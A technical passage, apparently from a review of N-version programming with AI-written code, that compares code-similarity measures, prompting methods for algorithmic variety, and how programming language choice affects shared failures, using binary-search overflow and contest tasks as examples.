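    int low = 0, high = a.length - 1;
    while (high >= low) {
        int mid = (low + high) / 2;
        if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
        if (a[mid] < key) low = mid + 1;
        else high = mid - 1;
    }
    return -1;
}
```

A recursive version has no loop and calls itself on the remaining half:

```java
int find(int[] a, int key, int low, int high) {
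    if (low > high) return -1;
    int mid = (low + high) / 2;
    if (a[mid] == key) return mid;
    return a[mid] < key ? find(a, key, mid + 1, high)
                        : find(a, key, low, mid - 1);
}
```

Both versions use 32-bit whole numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647. Suppose the array has 1.5 billion elements and the value is in the upper half. After one step, `low` is 750,000,000 and `high` is 1,499,999,999. Their sum is over that limit, so it wraps round to a negative number, and the program tries to read an element at a negative position. In Java it crashes, and in C the result is unpredictable. The two versions compute the same midpoints in the same order, so they fail on the same inputs.

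A repaired version computes the midpoint as `low + (high - low) / 2`, which can never exceed `high`. This changes about four of the loop version's 83 tokens and removes the failure. A structural difference is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two versions to fail on different inputs.

Programs that use different algorithms may still share a bug. Bloch points out that mergesort and other algorithms that repeatedly split their input have the same overflow problem. For example, a mergesort and a quicksort that uses the middle element as its pivot both calculate a midpoint, and that calculation can overflow on the same huge arrays.

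### Four types of clone

Researchers who look for duplicated code call a matching pair of fragments a clone. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) lists the usual four types of clone. The table adds examples from binary search.

| Type | What differs | Example | Which versions overflow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comments, spacing and layout | The loop version with and without comments | Both |
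| 2 | Also names, data types and fixed values | The loop version with `low` renamed `left` | Both |
| 3 | Also some added, removed or changed statements | The loop version and the repaired version | Only the loop version |
| 4 | The syntax as a whole, while the function stays the same | The loop version and the recursive version | Both |

A higher type doesn't mean a greater difference in failures. Even a type-2 change can remove the bug. In C, a programmer could do this just by declaring the three index variables as 64-bit numbers.

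Type 4 also fits faulty programs poorly. Wagner et al. (2016) note that an established definition requires the two fragments to perform the same computation, and they wanted a term for code that is only similar in function. Only the looser term covers versions with different bugs, because they give different answers on some inputs.

### Comparing text and structure

The simplest measures compare text. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts how many short runs of tokens two texts share. It rates the loop and repaired versions as nearly identical, and it marks a program down for renamed variables. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, added three parts that take account of how code works:

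CodeBLEU = 0.1 × text + 0.1 × weighted text + 0.4 × syntax tree + 0.4 × data flow

| Part | What it compares | What the binary-search repair changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Runs of tokens, as in BLEU | Very little |
| Weighted text | Single tokens, with keywords such as `while` counting five times as much as others | Very little, since no keyword changes |
| Syntax tree | How expressions and statements nest inside one another, ignoring names | A few branches, because the division now sits inside a sum |
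| Data flow | Which variables supply the value of each variable | Almost nothing, because `mid` still depends on `low` and `high` |

Ren and colleagues show why the data-flow part is needed with two functions that are identical except that one returns x and the other returns y. The syntax trees match perfectly, but the functions compute different things. Comparing data flow reveals this difference but misses others. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) compares two route-planning programs, one that always goes to the nearest unvisited place and one that always goes to the farthest. The code differs only in choosing a minimum or a maximum, and the programs match perfectly in both syntax trees and data flow.

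The weights in CodeBLEU come from a comparison with human ratings of program quality, so they aren't tuned to predict which inputs a program fails on. CodeBLEU also depends on the vocabulary of one language, so Nogueira and colleagues use it only to compare programs in the same language.

A program dependency graph ignores more differences in wording. Each node is a statement, and the links show which statements supply data to others and which decide whether others run. Swapping two statements that don't affect each other leaves the graph unchanged. Jangra and Muresan also replaced all variable names with one placeholder and all numbers with another. This removes differences in style but can also hide errors, because a program that adds 2 where it should add 1 then has the same graph as the correct program.

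### Embeddings and language models as judges

A code embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a program. The network is trained to give related programs similar lists, and the usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. Nobody has to specify which features matter, but that makes it hard to explain why two programs received a high score.

Jangra and Muresan also asked six commercial language models to rate pairs of contest solutions as identical, a variation, distinct or very distinct. Under their prompt, a loop and a recursive form of the same method count as a variation. A model that follows the prompt should group the loop and recursive binary searches, which is sensible when the question is about algorithms. It should also group the repaired version with them, because all three have the same algorithm, data structure and running time.

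They then tested how well each measure distinguished similar pairs from different ones on 100 random pairs. They treated the majority of the models' ratings as correct, leaving out a model's own rating when scoring that model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored about 0.85, embeddings 0.71 and dependency graphs 0.66. On 700 pairs chosen to include more borderline cases, dependency graphs fell to 0.58, while an embedding retrained on language models' ratings reached 0.73.

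These figures show agreement with language models, which may share the same blind spots. Human judges are not an easy replacement. Jangra and Muresan cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which agreement between people fell from 0.58 to 0.25 (0 is the agreement expected by chance) as the programs' texts grew further apart. The 0.25 was for programs that differed by at least 500 edits, and the contest solutions differed by 1,800 or more on average.

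Such measures are still useful for checking whether a model followed an instruction to use another algorithm, but they can't show whether doing so changed which inputs the program fails on.

### Comparing the steps a program takes

Zhang and Lu's own measure, BehaveSim, runs both programs and compares the partial solutions they pass through. For a sorting program, these are the successive orderings of the list. BehaveSim then works in four steps:

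1. Record each program's sequence of partial solutions on the same input.
2. Define a distance between any two partial solutions, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1.
3. Line up the two sequences so that the total distance is as small as possible. One step of a program may match several steps of the other, so a difference in speed alone costs little.
4. Divide the total by the length of the shorter sequence and subtract the result from 1.

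The final score is the average over many inputs and starting points.

Suppose the array has seven elements, in positions 0 to 6, and the value is in the last one. If the positions examined count as partial solutions, the loop and recursive versions both go through 3, 5, 6 and score 1. Another program checks every position from 0 to 6 in order. Its best alignment with 3, 5, 6 has a total distance of 7/6, so the score is 1 − (7/6)/3, or about 0.61.

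The repaired version also goes through 3, 5, 6, so its similarity to the faulty version is 1. The two differ only on a huge array, and BehaveSim would detect this only if the inputs included one. Even then, the average over all inputs would hardly change.

BehaveSim distinguishes algorithms better than the other measures on 30 hand-picked pairs of programs. The table gives Zhang and Lu's average scores for three kinds of pair.

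| Measure | Similar text, different steps and results | Different text, same steps and results | Different text and steps, same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Syntax tree | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Embedding (Jina) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| BehaveSim | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.46 |

The middle column includes recursive and loop forms of the same algorithm. For bubble sort, such a pair scores 0.23 on BLEU, 0.87 on CodeBLEU and 1.00 on BehaveSim. But the left-hand column averages only three pairs, and the examples were chosen for the BehaveSim paper itself.

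BehaveSim also requires comparable partial solutions. Jangra and Muresan decided against using it because many contest problems don't have them. For example, in Factovisors, the factorial component, there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a partial product and a partial count of prime factors.

### How many different programs are in a set?

All these measures compare two programs at a time. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, turn the pairwise similarities of a whole set into one number, which they interpret as the effective number of different items. For n programs, the similarities form a table K with n rows and n columns, and each program has a similarity of 1 with itself. Dividing every entry by n gives the normalised matrix K/n. If λ₁ to λₙ are its eigenvalues, then

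Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The eigenvalues are n numbers computed from the matrix, and here they are never negative and add up to 1. The sum in the brackets, with its minus sign, is their entropy, which is largest when they are all equal. If every similarity is either 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are easy to read: each group of identical programs contributes its share of the set, and the rest are zero. For three programs the results are:

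| Three programs | Eigenvalues of K/3 | Entropy | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one wholly dissimilar | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.637 | 1.89 |
| All wholly dissimilar | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 3 |

The score depends on the similarity measure used. If a text measure treats the loop and repaired binary searches as identical and the recursive one as completely dissimilar, the score is 1.89. A measure based on failures would group the loop version with the recursive one and set the repaired version apart, and the score would again be 1.89. The same score can therefore describe two different groupings, and only the grouping by failures matters for a vote.

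*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes that the score ranges from 1 to n, so sets should be similar in size for a fair comparison. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a measure of quality, since a set of programs broken in different ways could score very well. Jangra and Muresan use it with their retrained embedding to compare the variety of algorithms in model-written and human-written solutions.

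### Predicting shared failures from compressed text

A different approach is to look for a measure of output that predicts shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with file compression. As *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains, two objects take up less space when compressed together if the compressor can use information in one to reconstruct the other. With C for compressed size and xy for the two texts joined together, the normalised compression distance is

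(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two texts take 1,000 bytes each and 1,100 together, the distance is 0.1. If they take 1,900 together, it is 0.9.

Tieman and Markou collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended chat prompts from 38 language models. They measured the distances between models' answers, then shuffled the bytes within each answer and measured again. They subtracted what the shuffled distances predict from the original distances, which removes the effects of length and of which characters a model uses. The remainder is a score for how differently two models order their text. They then tested whether this score predicted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions.

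Higher scores were modestly associated with fewer shared wrong answers. Among models of similar ability whose answers were equally close in meaning, the correlation averaged −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four. A correlation of that size explains about 5% of the variation. Groups of five models chosen for a high diversity of scores gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar ability.

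The result depended on the correction for length and characters. Without it, a greater compression distance was associated with slightly more shared wrong answers. Difference in meaning alone predicted almost nothing. The result was also weaker with two common compressors, gzip and bzip2, and with better embeddings for measuring closeness in meaning.

Tieman and Markou's data are chat and quiz answers, not programs. Their score might help someone choose which models should write the versions, if the relationship also holds for code. It compares models, so it doesn't indicate whether two instructions to the same model would produce different failures. Compression distance applied directly to programs would have the same trouble as BLEU with the binary-search repair, because the faulty and repaired texts are nearly the same.

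### Comparing the failures themselves

The direct test compares the versions' failure vectors. A failure vector is the list of one version's passes and failures over a fixed set of tests. For the binary searches, three tests are enough to show what the structural measures miss:

| Test | Loop version | Recursive version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 elements | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1.5 billion elements, value in the lower half | Pass | Pass | Pass |
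| 1.5 billion elements, value in the upper half | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Failure vectors record which versions fail on which inputs, and whether a one-out-of-two system works depends only on this. Ron and colleagues compare two vectors with a correlation called phi, which is 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same tests and close to 0 if their failures are unrelated. Nogueira and colleagues count shared failures and compare them with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail 10 and 20 tests out of 100, the expected number is 10 × 20 / 100 = 2. This calculation assumes that all tests are equally hard, so Nogueira and colleagues analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

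Neither calculation works without failures. Phi is undefined for the repaired binary search, because a version that never fails has no failures to correlate. Ron and colleagues ran 48 AI-written versions on a million inputs each, and 27 of the versions never failed. Such a version could still fail on up to about 3 inputs in a million (at 95% confidence), and the test does not show which inputs those are or whether another version fails on them too.

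More random tests may not help. The binary-search bug needs an array of about a billion elements, or roughly 4 gigabytes, so a tester who generates arrays of up to 10,000 elements will never find it. Testers can aim for extreme inputs, but then the share of failed tests no longer measures how often the program would fail in use. Researchers can also choose harder tasks. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that models nearly always solved, because these produced too few failures to compare. Their results are therefore weak evidence about easy components, where the remaining failures are rare.

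A wrong oracle can also make versions appear to share a failure, because it marks every correct version as wrong on the same input. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), an analysis of 67 language models, originally reported that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics questions. An audit later traced 16 of those cases to faulty grading and one to a truncated answer, leaving no question that every model failed.

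## Do models use a different algorithm when asked to?

Asking a model for a different algorithm can change which inputs a version fails on only if the model uses that algorithm. Models almost always write the algorithm a prompt names on textbook tasks, but they often still use their usual approach on programming-contest problems. Some ways of asking work much better than others on those problems.

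### What models write when nobody asks for variety

Lee, Chon and colleagues (2025), in *How Diversely Can Language Models Solve Problems?*, counted the algorithms in sets of correct solutions to contest problems. They generated 100 programs per problem with open models and 20 with OpenAI's models, discarded those that failed the tests, and used a small language model to group the rest by algorithm. On easy problems from the contest site AtCoder, sets of 25 correct solutions contained about three algorithms on average when people wrote them and about two when models did. The effective number of algorithms, which weights each one by how often it occurred, was 2.1 for people, 1.5 to 1.7 for versions of DeepSeek Coder, and 1.2 for GPT-4o, which solved the most problems. The grouping was rough. In one case, the small model put a program that computes N³ in the same group as one that lists all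 N³ combinations and counts them.

Jangra and Muresan measured the same thing on a larger scale in October 2026, with 24 models and the 1,000 test problems of their DivAlgo benchmark. For each problem and model they took these steps:

1. Send the same plain request for a C++ program 50 times, at temperature 0.8.
2. Compile the programs, run them on 15 tests and keep only those that pass every test.
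3. Calculate the Vendi score, the effective number of different programs, using similarities from their retrained embedding.
4. Calculate it for correct human solutions to the same problem, of which there were about 27 on average.

The highest-scoring model, Gemini-3.8-flash, scored 4.84, and the human solutions scored 14.27. This comparison favours the model, because larger sets can score higher and the model had about 43 correct programs per problem. With equal numbers of programs on the same problems, the model scored 4.18 and people scored 13.29, so the model had about 31% of the human variety.

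The score adds up partial differences, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that people used 14 algorithms. For example, 25 programs that are all half similar to one another would score about 9. The embedding also treats two versions of one algorithm as slightly different. On a few hand-picked pairs of Python programs, it gave an average similarity of 0.87 for the same algorithm written differently and 0.65 for different algorithms. Many people with different coding habits wrote the human solutions, so some of the difference between the human and model scores may come from style. Lee and colleagues found a smaller gap using a count that ignores style, which is consistent with this.

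Models also tend to choose the approach most people choose. Each DivAlgo problem has two human solutions that take different approaches. Jangra and Muresan found a correlation of 0.695 between how popular an approach was among people and how much the models preferred it. Two models given the same plain request are therefore likely to produce the same algorithm.

### How training narrows the range

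Part of the cause is the training that follows a model's first pass over large amounts of text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, point to the people who rate a model's answers, who tend to prefer familiar text. A second kind of training, used for code, rewards programs that pass tests. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, software runs them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the ones that passed.

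Suppose a model correctly solves a problem by sorting in 60% of its attempts and with a hash table in 20%, and gets the rest wrong. Sorting earns three times as many rewards as the hash table, so training strengthens it more. The reward doesn't penalize writing the same program again. *PRISM*, a 2026 paper on sampling, notes that once a model's attempts are all variants of one solution, further training has little else to reward and improvement stalls.

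*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using JPlag, a plagiarism detector for code that largely ignores variable names and layout. After training that rewarded only correctness, a model's programs for a given problem became more alike in 57.2% of 2,745 comparisons and less alike in 36.1%. The average change was small, at 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1.

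Other training can have the opposite effect. Lee and colleagues compared a DeepSeek model before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The tuned model used fewer algorithms on AtCoder's easy problems but more on the harder sets.

Le Bronnec and colleagues then added a reward for variety. They calculate each program's share from how much the average difference within the group changes when that program is removed, so a program that makes the group more varied gains and a near-copy of another loses. Variety was higher than in the untrained models in 77.4% of comparisons. On a set of short Python tasks, the model Qwen3-8B reached a JPlag variety of 0.93, against 0.31 after training for correctness alone. Its programs also passed the tests on the first attempt 90% of the time, instead of 79%.

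Raising the temperature increased variety much less than the extra reward did. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, doubling the temperature after correctness-only training raised variety from 0.30 to 0.42, while the extra reward raised it to 0.82. Rewarding variety without correctness made the programs collapse.

It's less clear how many new *algorithms* this training recovers. JPlag can rate two programs as different when they organise the same algorithm differently, so a model can earn the reward by restructuring its code. On one set of contest problems, the reward raised Qwen3-8B's JPlag variety from 0.37 to 0.47, but its embedding-based Vendi score barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.39. The Vendi score rose on the other two sets, in one case from 1.24 to 2.71.

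### Asking for something else

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change how they ask. One way is to raise the temperature and send the same request, such as "Write a C++ program that decides whether m divides n!", as many times as needed.

In verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers at once, each with a probability: "Write five possible programs for this problem and give the probability of each." Zhang and colleagues proposed it because a model asked for one answer at a time keeps returning its most typical one. A list of five leaves room for less typical answers. The probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that, on general questions, the method did about as well as asking for all the answers together without probabilities.

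Repeated generation with exclusions shows the model its earlier programs:

1. Ask for a program in the ordinary way.
2. Send the problem again with that program attached, and add: "This solution is already known. Use a fundamentally different algorithm."
3. Continue until there are five programs, attaching all the earlier ones each time.
4. Start again with the bare problem.

Jangra and Muresan ran ten of these chains per problem. They compared the methods on three open models. The table shows the results for the strongest model, Gemma-4-31b, with equal numbers of model-written and human programs for each problem.

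| Method | Programs that passed the tests | Vendi score | Share of the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 | 26% |
| Plain request, temperature 0.8 | 76.8% | 4.14 | 31% |
| Plain request, temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 | 35% |
| Verbalized sampling | 73.0% | 7.45 | 57% |
| Repeated generation with exclusions | 74.2% | 8.83 | 66% |

On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from both humans and the model, repeated generation reached 70.5% of the human score. Showing the model what it had already written more than doubled its variety and lowered correctness by less than three percentage points. The weaker Phi-4's score rose less, from 3.22 to 4.16, and its share of correct programs fell more, from 31% to 24%.

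Lee and colleagues recommended temperatures above 1 and mixing models. Both help in DivAlgo, but less than asking for a different algorithm. Pooling plain answers from all 24 models scored 6.69, compared with 4.32 for the best single model's plain answers and 8.83 for Gemma-4-31b when repeatedly asked for a different algorithm. If most models prefer the same popular approach, adding models mainly produces more copies of that approach. Pooling varied answers from three models scored 9.53 but required three times as much generation.

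### Banning what the model has already used

Denial prompting is more specific about what to avoid. *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a test of creativity. A model solves the problem and then, in a second request, lists the techniques its program uses, choosing from a fixed list that includes loops, recursion, sorting and hash maps. The software picks one of the techniques the model listed at random and adds it to the problem statement under the words "DO NOT use the following techniques". The cycle repeats up to five times.

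Lu and colleagues tried this on 199 of the easiest problems from the contest site Codeforces. These are GPT-4's results:

| Banned techniques | Programs that passed the tests | Programs that obeyed every ban | Programs that did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 100% | 16.2% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75.4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5.2% | 33.0% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 14.4% | 0% |

GPT-4 solved few of these problems even without a ban, so a current model would probably do better. But some combinations of bans may leave hardly any way to write the program. One problem ended up with bans on "for" loops, "if" statements, "while" loops, sorting and tuples, and few of the human solutions to the benchmark's problems would have satisfied three or more bans.

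Many of the bans also concern notation. A programmer can replace a "for" loop with a "while" loop without changing the algorithm. A ban on all loops would turn the loop version of binary search into the recursive version, which overflows on the same arrays. A ban on "computing n! in full" is more useful for getting varied versions than a ban on loops, because it rules out a method and the mistakes that come with it.

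### Hints that change the algorithm

Prompts can also change the algorithm without mentioning one. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) added hints to 11 programming tasks and ran 46,535 tests on 15 model configurations. Eight were textbook problems, such as calculating Fibonacci numbers or finding the shortest path through a network. Three were closer to everyday software, such as a rate limiter, which decides whether a user has sent too many requests. A classifier identified each program's algorithm from its syntax tree and agreed with a manual check on 87 of 100 samples.

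One hint about memory began "Memory Critical: This runs on embedded devices with very limited RAM." Persona hints described the model as a computer science professor or a junior developer fresh from a coding bootcamp. The table shows some of the largest shifts, averaged over the models.

| Task | Algorithm counted | Use under one hint | Use under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every node of a tree | Recursion | 89% (readability) | 0% (little memory) |
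| Calculate Fibonacci numbers | Matrix exponentiation | 43% (professor) | 0% (junior developer) |
| Evaluate an arithmetic expression | Passing the text to Python's `eval` | 70% (prototype) | 6% (job interview) |
| Add up each run of k numbers | Sliding window, which updates the previous sum | 97% (speed) | 47% (correctness) |

Matrix exponentiation finds a Fibonacci number by repeatedly multiplying a small table of numbers by itself. `eval` runs any text as code, which is dangerous if a stranger supplies the text.

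Models responded differently to the professor persona on the Fibonacci task. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote matrix exponentiation and passed every test, GPT-5 tried it in four of five runs but failed all five, and Gemini 3 Flash used plain recursion and passed. Across all models, 80% of programs passed under the professor persona and 100% under the junior developer persona. Hints about memory had a much worse effect on some tasks. The share of correct rate limiters fell from 68% with no constraint in the prompt to 11% with the memory hint.

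Even team names, project codenames and colour themes seemed to matter. In 48% of the cases with these neutral hints, how often the model used some algorithm differed by more than 15 percentage points between hints. Some of this is probably chance. The main test ran each commercial model five times per hint, so one unusual answer changes an algorithm's share by 20 points. Even at temperature 0, identical prompts produced more than one algorithm in about a sixth of cases. The shifts of roughly 40 to 90 points in the table are much too large to be chance, but the evidence on codenames is weaker.

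### Naming the algorithm

Narula and colleagues got far better control by naming the algorithm, for example asking for Fibonacci numbers using matrix exponentiation. They made 120 such requests across three tasks and three models, and every program passed its tests. GPT-5, which had failed with matrix exponentiation under the professor persona, used it correctly in all five runs when asked for it by name.

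The program used the requested algorithm in 118 of the 120 cases. In the other two, GPT-5 kept a list of nodes still to visit instead of using Morris traversal, which avoids that list by temporarily changing the links in the tree. The count of 118 includes programs labeled with a different name for the same method, such as "bottom-up tabulation" for dynamic programming (building an answer from stored answers to smaller problems). Only 73 programs matched the requested label exactly.

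Models followed such requests much less often when Jangra and Muresan tested them on contest problems. Each prompt named a general approach, a technique and data structures, all taken from one of the two human solutions. A simplified example is "Use this approach: dynamic programming, with a two-dimensional table." After identifying the approach each model normally used, they found that naming it raised its use from 91.5% to 93.8%. Naming the other approach raised its use from 15.4% to 34.7%, so about two-thirds of the programs still didn't use it.

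The difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the difference. Textbooks describe matrix exponentiation for Fibonacci numbers in full, so naming the method almost gives the solution. Naming dynamic programming is only a start on a contest problem, because the model still has to work out which smaller problems to solve and how their answers combine. It may return to a method it can complete. If it uses dynamic programming but gets the program wrong, the program fails the tests and doesn't count.

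The results also depend on scoring. Narula and colleagues' result would have been 61% instead of 98% if they had required exact labels, while DivAlgo uses a language model to choose labels from fixed lists. DivAlgo also separates a model's usual approach from the alternative. The 120 textbook requests may include algorithms that the models would have chosen anyway, which would make those requests easier to follow. For approaches the models already preferred, DivAlgo's result was 93.8%, close to Narula and colleagues' 98%.

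A second DivAlgo test checks whether ten correct programs include at least one match for each of the two human solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems on which Gemma-4-31b passed. The last column gives the percentage for ten other human solutions.

| What differs between the two human solutions | Plain request | Both approaches named | Repeated generation | Other human solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
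| General approach | 28.2 | 46.6 | 60.8 | 70.0 |
| Technique within the approach | 21.8 | 40.9 | 37.9 | 59.0 |
| Data structure only | 10.0 | 15.5 | 23.3 | 79.6 |

Gemma-4-31b found both general approaches more often when it had to avoid its earlier programs than when the prompt named the approaches. A model that chooses its own alternative can pick one it is able to complete. This advantage depends on the model's ability, and the two weaker models did slightly better when the prompt named the approaches.

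Data structures were the hardest to change. The best result was 23.3%, against 79.6% for people, but the sample was only 90 problems, so the uncertainty is about nine points either way. An instruction such as "Keep the factors of m in a hash table" is more concrete than DivAlgo's labels and may work better, but the finished code would still need checking.

### Only the correct programs count

None of these measures of algorithmic variety show where programs fail, which is what a vote depends on. Both Lee and colleagues and Jangra and Muresan discard every program that fails a test before they measure anything, so their results show only that a model can solve a problem in several ways. A program that tries an unfamiliar algorithm and gets it wrong on a few inputs would be the most informative for N-version programming, but it is excluded. Programs that pass DivAlgo's 15 tests may still contain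 rare mistakes, and nobody ran them on further inputs to check.

Narula and colleagues looked at where programs using matrix exponentiation failed. Of 17 Fibonacci programs that attempted it and failed their tests, 15 were wrong for n no greater than 2 and the other two for larger values. Special cases like the first few values of n could give an algorithm its own failure region, but Narula and colleagues didn't report whether faulty programs with other algorithms failed on the same values.

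## Does another programming language move the failures?

A change of language is easier to enforce than a change of algorithm, because a Java compiler rejects a program written in C++. The effect on failures depends on the mistake. Another language can make the mistake impossible, turn a silent wrong answer into a visible crash, or leave the mistake unchanged.

### Which mistakes depend on the language?

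*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) analyzes 86,726 AI-written programs that failed to compile or crashed. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust for 1,651 contest problems. A language model sorted the errors by cause, and its labels matched human labels 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and kind of error. The table lists the main causes of crashes in programs written from a plain prompt.

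| Cause of the crash | C | C++ | Java | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position outside an array | 1,510 | 970 | 1,845 | 1,603 |
| Out of memory | 946 | 173 | 62 | 30 |
| Number too large for its type | 145 | 62 | 220 | 2,508 |
| Recursion too deep | 35 | 130 | 580 | 166 |
| Input in an unexpected format | 36 | 69 | 1,045 | 1,264 |
| All crashes | 2,955 | 1,616 | 4,051 | 5,700 |

The choice of language removes more memory failures than failures of any other kind. C leaves the programmer to decide how much memory to reserve, and 946 C programs tried to reserve more than they could get. Java and ordinary Rust code also prevent a program from using memory it has already released, although this mistake caused less than 3% of the crashes in any language. No language prevents the model from writing a wrong array position, but Java and Rust check every position and stop the program if it is invalid.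 One Java program in the collection read position i − 2 in a loop that began at i = 1.

A debug build of a Rust program stops when a whole number grows too large for its type, while C, C++ and Java programs usually carry on with a wrong number. The 2,508 overflow crashes in Rust are therefore not evidence that models calculate worse in Rust. The same calculation fails on the same inputs in all four languages, so a one-out-of-two system gains nothing from changing the language.

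Changing the language can help a majority vote. Suppose three versions overflow on the same input. One in C++ and one in Java may produce the same wrong number and win the vote. If two of the versions are in Rust and stop without answering, only one answer is left, and the system can at least detect that something went wrong.

Versions in different languages can fail on different inputs because they read input differently. C and C++ programs usually read numbers with functions that skip blank lines, while Java and Rust programs tend to read line by line and crash on an unexpected line. An extra blank line could therefore crash a Java version but not a C++ version. But Nogueira, Vieira and Campos warn that the C and C++ programs can also read the wrong values and print a wrong answer. Deep recursion could similarly cause a failure in Java but not in C++, because Java allows less of it by default.

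These figures cover only crashes and compilation errors, not programs that ran normally and printed a wrong answer. They also don't show whether a model's C++ and Java programs for the same problem failed on the same inputs.

Misreading the task is the clearest example of a mistake that no language removes. In 3n+1, a program receives two numbers, i and j, and looks for the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them. The original task statement, Universidad de Valladolid OJ's *The 3n+1 problem*, doesn't guarantee that i is the smaller number. Many programmers assumed that it was and wrote a loop from i to j. If i is larger, that loop never runs in Pascal (`for k := i to j`), C (`for (k=i; k<=j; k++)`) or Rust (`for k in i..=j`). Van der Meulen found one form of this mistake in 26% of the human programs he analysed.

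### Three tasks in four languages

Almeida and colleagues tested how often AI-written versions in different languages fail together. They used 3n+1, Factovisors, and a third contest task called Factors and Factorials, which asks how many times each prime number divides N!. Five of their 14 models were commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 mini. The other nine were open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. The models wrote programs in C, C++, Java and Pascal, at five temperatures where the service allowed it. The study made 24,800 requests per task. Each prompt gave the original task statement and asked for code alone. The main analysis uses the first program from each request, before any correction.

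The researchers counted a program as unusable if it failed to compile or got every test wrong. The first two tasks had 5,000 tests each and the third had 99, with a time limit of about 0.2 seconds per test. For comparison, the researchers also ran old human submissions to the same tasks, using at most one per author in each language. These included 15,295 usable programs for 3n+1 but only 935 for Factovisors.

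The 3n+1 tests paired every i from 1 to 100 with every j from 1 to 50. In 3,725 of these 5,000 pairs, i is larger than j. There were also exactly 3,725 tests that more than 20% of the human programs failed, and the same number that more than 20% of the open-weight models' programs failed. The failures in both groups apparently came from the same misreading of the task. This mistake was rare in the commercial models' programs, about 2.5% of which failed on these inputs, compared with about 43% of the human programs.

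Commercial models had their own shared problem in Factors and Factorials, where more than 20% of their programs failed on 98 of the 99 tests. Almeida and colleagues suspect that requirements such as the exact layout of the output caused these failures. Among usable commercial programs, 89% in C, 87% in C++, 86% in Java and 89% in Pascal failed at least one test, so changing the language did almost nothing to prevent the failures.

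### The improvement ratio

The researchers measured the benefit of a second version with the improvement ratio, which is the probability that a single version fails divided by the probability that both fail together. Van der Meulen and Revilla had used the same measure for human-written programs. A ratio of 200 means that when the first version fails, the second also fails 1 time in 200.

The ratio depends heavily on how reliable the versions are, so a comparison between languages needs pools of equal reliability. Like Popov and colleagues, the researchers formed these pools by removing the least reliable programs first. The table shows the 3n+1 results at an average failure probability of 0.00005, or 50,000 failures per billion inputs for a single version.

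| Pair | Improvement ratio | Failures of the pair per billion inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Human C++ with human Java | 192.8 | 259 |
| Two programs from the whole AI pool | 4,790 | 10 |
| Independent failures, for comparison | 20,000 | 2.5 |
| AI C++ with AI Java | 44,378 | 1.1 |

On Factovisors, the human pair (C++ with Java) did better than the AI pair, with a ratio of 816.7 against 349.4 at a failure probability of 0.0001. The AI pools had enough good programs to measure the ratio down to a probability of 0.0000005, where it was 2,151, but there were too few human programs for a comparison at that level. On Factors and Factorials, AI-written C with Java reached a ratio of 1,362 at 0.0001.

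Almeida and colleagues conclude that requiring a particular language makes models construct the algorithm differently and avoid many shared failures. The comparison of 44,378 with 4,790 is weaker support for this than it looks, because the pool behind the smaller figure already mixes all four languages. If the pool consists mostly of programs that passed every test, about seven in ten random pairs from it combine two languages. A comparison with pairs in the same language would be fairer. For pairs of C++ programs, the researchers report a ratio of 3,850 at a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, but this can't be compared directly with 44,378, which was measured at a different level of reliability.

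The pools also mix programs from different models. Commercial models wrote only 5 faulty but usable C++ programs for 3n+1, compared with 118 in Java. The faults in the two languages may therefore come from different models, so part of the apparent effect of language could be due to the model. Across 224 problems, Nogueira and colleagues found that mixing languages had a much smaller effect than mixing models.

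### Can a pair really be better than independent?

If two versions each fail with probability p and their failures are independent, the pair fails with probability p², and the improvement ratio is p / p² = 1/p. At p = 0.00005, this is 20,000. The AI pair's ratio was more than twice that, which would mean that inputs that are harder than average in C++ tend to be easier than average in Java. Littlewood and Miller's theory allows this, but a ratio can also be this high because very few faults are left in the pools.

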